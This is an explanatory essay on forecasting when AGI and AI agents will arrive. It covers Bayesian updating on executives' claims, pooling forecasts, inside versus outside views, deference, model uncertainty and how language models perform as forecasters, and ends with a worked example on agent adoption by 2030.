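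Suppose a reader gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, or odds of 3 to 7, and then hears a company leader say it will. The reader thinks the leader would have an 80% chance of saying this if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, perhaps because he needs investors. The statement therefore multiplies the odds by 80/60, or 1.33, and raises the reader's probability to 36%. If the leader had only a 20% chance of saying it when it was false, the statement would multiply the odds by four and raise the probability to 63%.

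The leader who says "by 2030" too readily gives us more information when he doesn't say it. He would hold back 20% of the time if the forecast were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so his failure to say it halves the odds that it is true and lowers the probability from 30% to 18%. It is therefore worth noticing when an executive who usually promises AGI soon starts to sound doubtful.

Now suppose ten leaders say "by 2030", and each is as weak a source as the first. If they reached their views independently, the reader could multiply the odds by 1.33 ten times and move from 30% to 88%. If nine of them were repeating the first, she should stay at 36%. If the ten statements contained as much information as about three independent ones, she should be at 50%. A reader who treats copied forecasts as independent can therefore become far too confident, even if every forecaster is honest.

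The 80% and the 60% are hard to choose. A forecaster's record would help, but for AGI these numbers are usually hunches about other people's hunches. Writing them down is still useful because someone who wants to move from 30% to 88% based on what ten executives say has to claim that the ten are independent, and most people would see that they aren't.

### Pooling two forecasts

Often a reader has two people's probabilities and no good reason to prefer either. If one gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and the other gives it 60%, their average is 35%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root. The odds are 0.111 and 1.5, so the result is 0.408, or a probability of 29%.

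Averaging the two forecasts makes sense if the reader thinks one forecaster is right but doesn't know which. The average's Brier score also can never be worse than the average of the two forecasters' scores. If AGI arrives by 2035, the forecasters score 0.81 and 0.16, an average of about 0.49, while the averaged forecast of 35% scores 0.42.

The case for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether the reader pools the forecasts before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose both forecasters learn something that multiplies the odds by four. Their forecasts rise to 31% and 86%, which average 58%. But if the reader averages the original forecasts first, getting 35%, and then applies the evidence, she gets 68%. With the geometric mean she gets 62% in either order. A defender of the average can reply that the evidence should also make her trust the second forecaster more,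 since he had thought the event more likely, and that giving him the right extra weight produces 68% in either order.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extreme forecasts. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead of 10%, the average falls only to 30%, but the geometric mean falls to 4%. That is appropriate if he knows something that nearly rules AGI out, but it gives him too much influence if he just likes to sound certain.

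Neither rule is right when the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 30%, and each moves to 60% after finding an independent reason to expect AGI. Both rules give 60%, but someone who knew both reasons should be at 84%. But AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and look at the same charts, and disagree about whether the trends will last. For them, the average seems the better default.

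### Inside and outside views

A forecaster takes an outside view when she starts from what happened in similar cases, and an inside view when she reasons from the details of the case itself. To forecast how soon half of all firms will use AI agents, she could take the outside view and start with how long earlier business technologies took to spread that widely, or take the inside view and start with what agents can do, what they cost and what might stop firms from buying them.

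The outside view depends on which cases count as similar. Adoption of agents would take decades if it followed the pattern of electricity but much less time if it followed that of generative AI's first two years, and both are plausible precedents. Forecasters usually choose between them using inside-view reasoning about what makes agents easy or hard to adopt.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people in the effective altruism community now use "outside view" for many methods besides counting similar cases. These include drawing an analogy, extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a known bias and distrusting conclusions that sound weird. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method instead.

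One person might forecast AI dates by citing electrification, another by extending METR's time horizons and a third by adopting the LEAP experts' median of 2050. All three could say they were taking the outside view, but their dates would be decades apart and would need different evidence to support them. The broad distinction between inside and outside views can still remind a forecaster absorbed in technical details to look at precedents, provided she then says which ones she used.

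Deference needs particular care because it hides the fact that one person's view is copied from another's. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) distinguishes a person's independent impression from their "all-things-considered belief", which also gives weight to what other people think. An independent impression can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. Aird tries to keep track of both and recommends that others do the same. According to *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the distinction was little used until about 2017, when Katja Grace of AI Impacts applied it in several posts.

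Suppose a famous forecaster on a panel has the independent impression that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, and four colleagues' impressions are 20% each. The average is 28%. If each colleague first moves halfway towards the famous forecaster, they report 40%, and the average rises to 44%. The famous forecaster's opinion then has 60% of the weight instead of 20%, and nobody could tell from the five answers. Panels should therefore collect independent impressions and let whoever combines them decide how much extra weight expertise deserves. A person making a decision alone should use her all-things-considered belief, since it would be odd to ignore people who know more than she does.

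### Doubt about the model itself

A model's probability assumes that the model is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) examines the consequences of this for the risk that a particle collider might cause a catastrophe. If a physicist's argument puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance that the argument contains a mistake is probably much larger. If the argument is flawed, one in a billion is no longer the right figure to use, though the flaw doesn't make the catastrophe likely.

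Their remedy is to consider both possibilities:

chance of the event = (chance the model is sound × chance of the event if it is) + (chance the model is flawed × chance of the event if it is)

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model gave at most a 4% chance of the research speed-up that followed in November. If a reader had thought there was a 25% chance that the model's structure was wrong, and a 20% chance of the speed-up in that case, her forecast would have been 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20%, or 8%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the model was wrong.

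Both of the added numbers are hunches, so a forecaster who begins with a model still relies on judgement. The correction matters most when the model gives a probability near 0% or 100%. A forecast of 50% changes much less, because a reader who doubts the model will often be near the middle anyway. The reader should also check whether the modellers have already widened their ranges to allow for mistakes, because correcting for them again would count the same doubt twice.

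### AI systems as forecasters

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, late 2025) reported results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of human and language-model forecasts. After adjusting for question difficulty, superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.081) than the best model, GPT-4.5 (0.101). Several models had overtaken the general public. A straight-line projection put the models level with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

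The institute has since announced that several models are "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters". Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' scores date from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The models have improved since then but are still compared with the 2024 scores. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but Bastani and colleagues also acknowledged that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had answered none of the same questions.

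Another objection is that some models copy market forecasts. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the current prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market while relying heavily on market-based trackers. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market probability was in the low 90s. But moving from 92% to 100% on one correct forecast improves the Brier score by less than 0.01, so that example alone is weak evidence.

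Even if a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, that would be little evidence that it can predict when AGI will arrive, because the benchmark's questions mostly concern familiar statistics and events over much shorter periods. Language models are also trained on many of the published AGI forecasts. A model's estimate may just repeat them, and asking ten models could add no independent evidence.

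### A worked example: AI agents by 2030

Suppose a retailer wants to know whether AI agents will be in wide use by the end of 2030. Its analyst first needs a question that will have a definite answer. She asks whether at least half of US firms will report regularly using software that carries out several steps of work without a person approving each one, according to a national business survey that December. This measures how many firms use agents, but not how much work the agents do.

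Before reading anyone else's forecast, she writes down her independent impression, 35%. She then lists ten earlier business technologies before looking up how fast each one spread, so that she can't choose the precedents that suit her. In this invented example, two of the ten spread from 5% to 50% of firms within five years, which suggests a probability of 20%.

Next she builds a small model. About 10% of firms regularly used AI of any kind in late 2025, so she guesses that 5% used agents. She assumes that use will follow an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a steady rate. For half of firms to use agents in five years, that ratio has to rise from 1:19 to 1:1, which takes 4.2 doublings, or one every 14 months. She thinks growth that fast is about as likely as not, so the model's estimate is a 50% chance. If 10% of firms already used agents, a doubling every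 19 months would be enough. A better survey of current use might therefore help her more than another expert's opinion.

She gives the curve a 70% chance of being a good description, and otherwise uses the 20% from earlier technologies. This gives 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. She looks for a decisive fact that the model misses, such as a new law that forbids agents to make payments, and finds none. An impressive demonstration she saw last week doesn't count. She has no record to show whether her impression (35%) or her model (41%) is more accurate, so she averages them and gets 38%.

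Several AI executives have said that agents will be everywhere by 2030. The analyst thinks they would probably say this whether or not it was true, and that they influence one another. She therefore counts them together as one weak source and multiplies her odds by 1.33, which raises her forecast to 45%. If she had treated ten of them as independent sources and multiplied by 1.33 for each, her forecast would have reached 92%.

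She publishes the 45% with the steps behind it, so that a colleague can change the starting share or the weight on the curve. She also sets a date for checking it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance which observable developments will make them reassess, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. Her obvious test is the survey at the end of 2027, when about 15% of firms should be using agents if half are to use them by the end of 2030. If the survey finds only 8%, the ratio of users to non-users would have to double every ten months after that, and she should lower her forecast.
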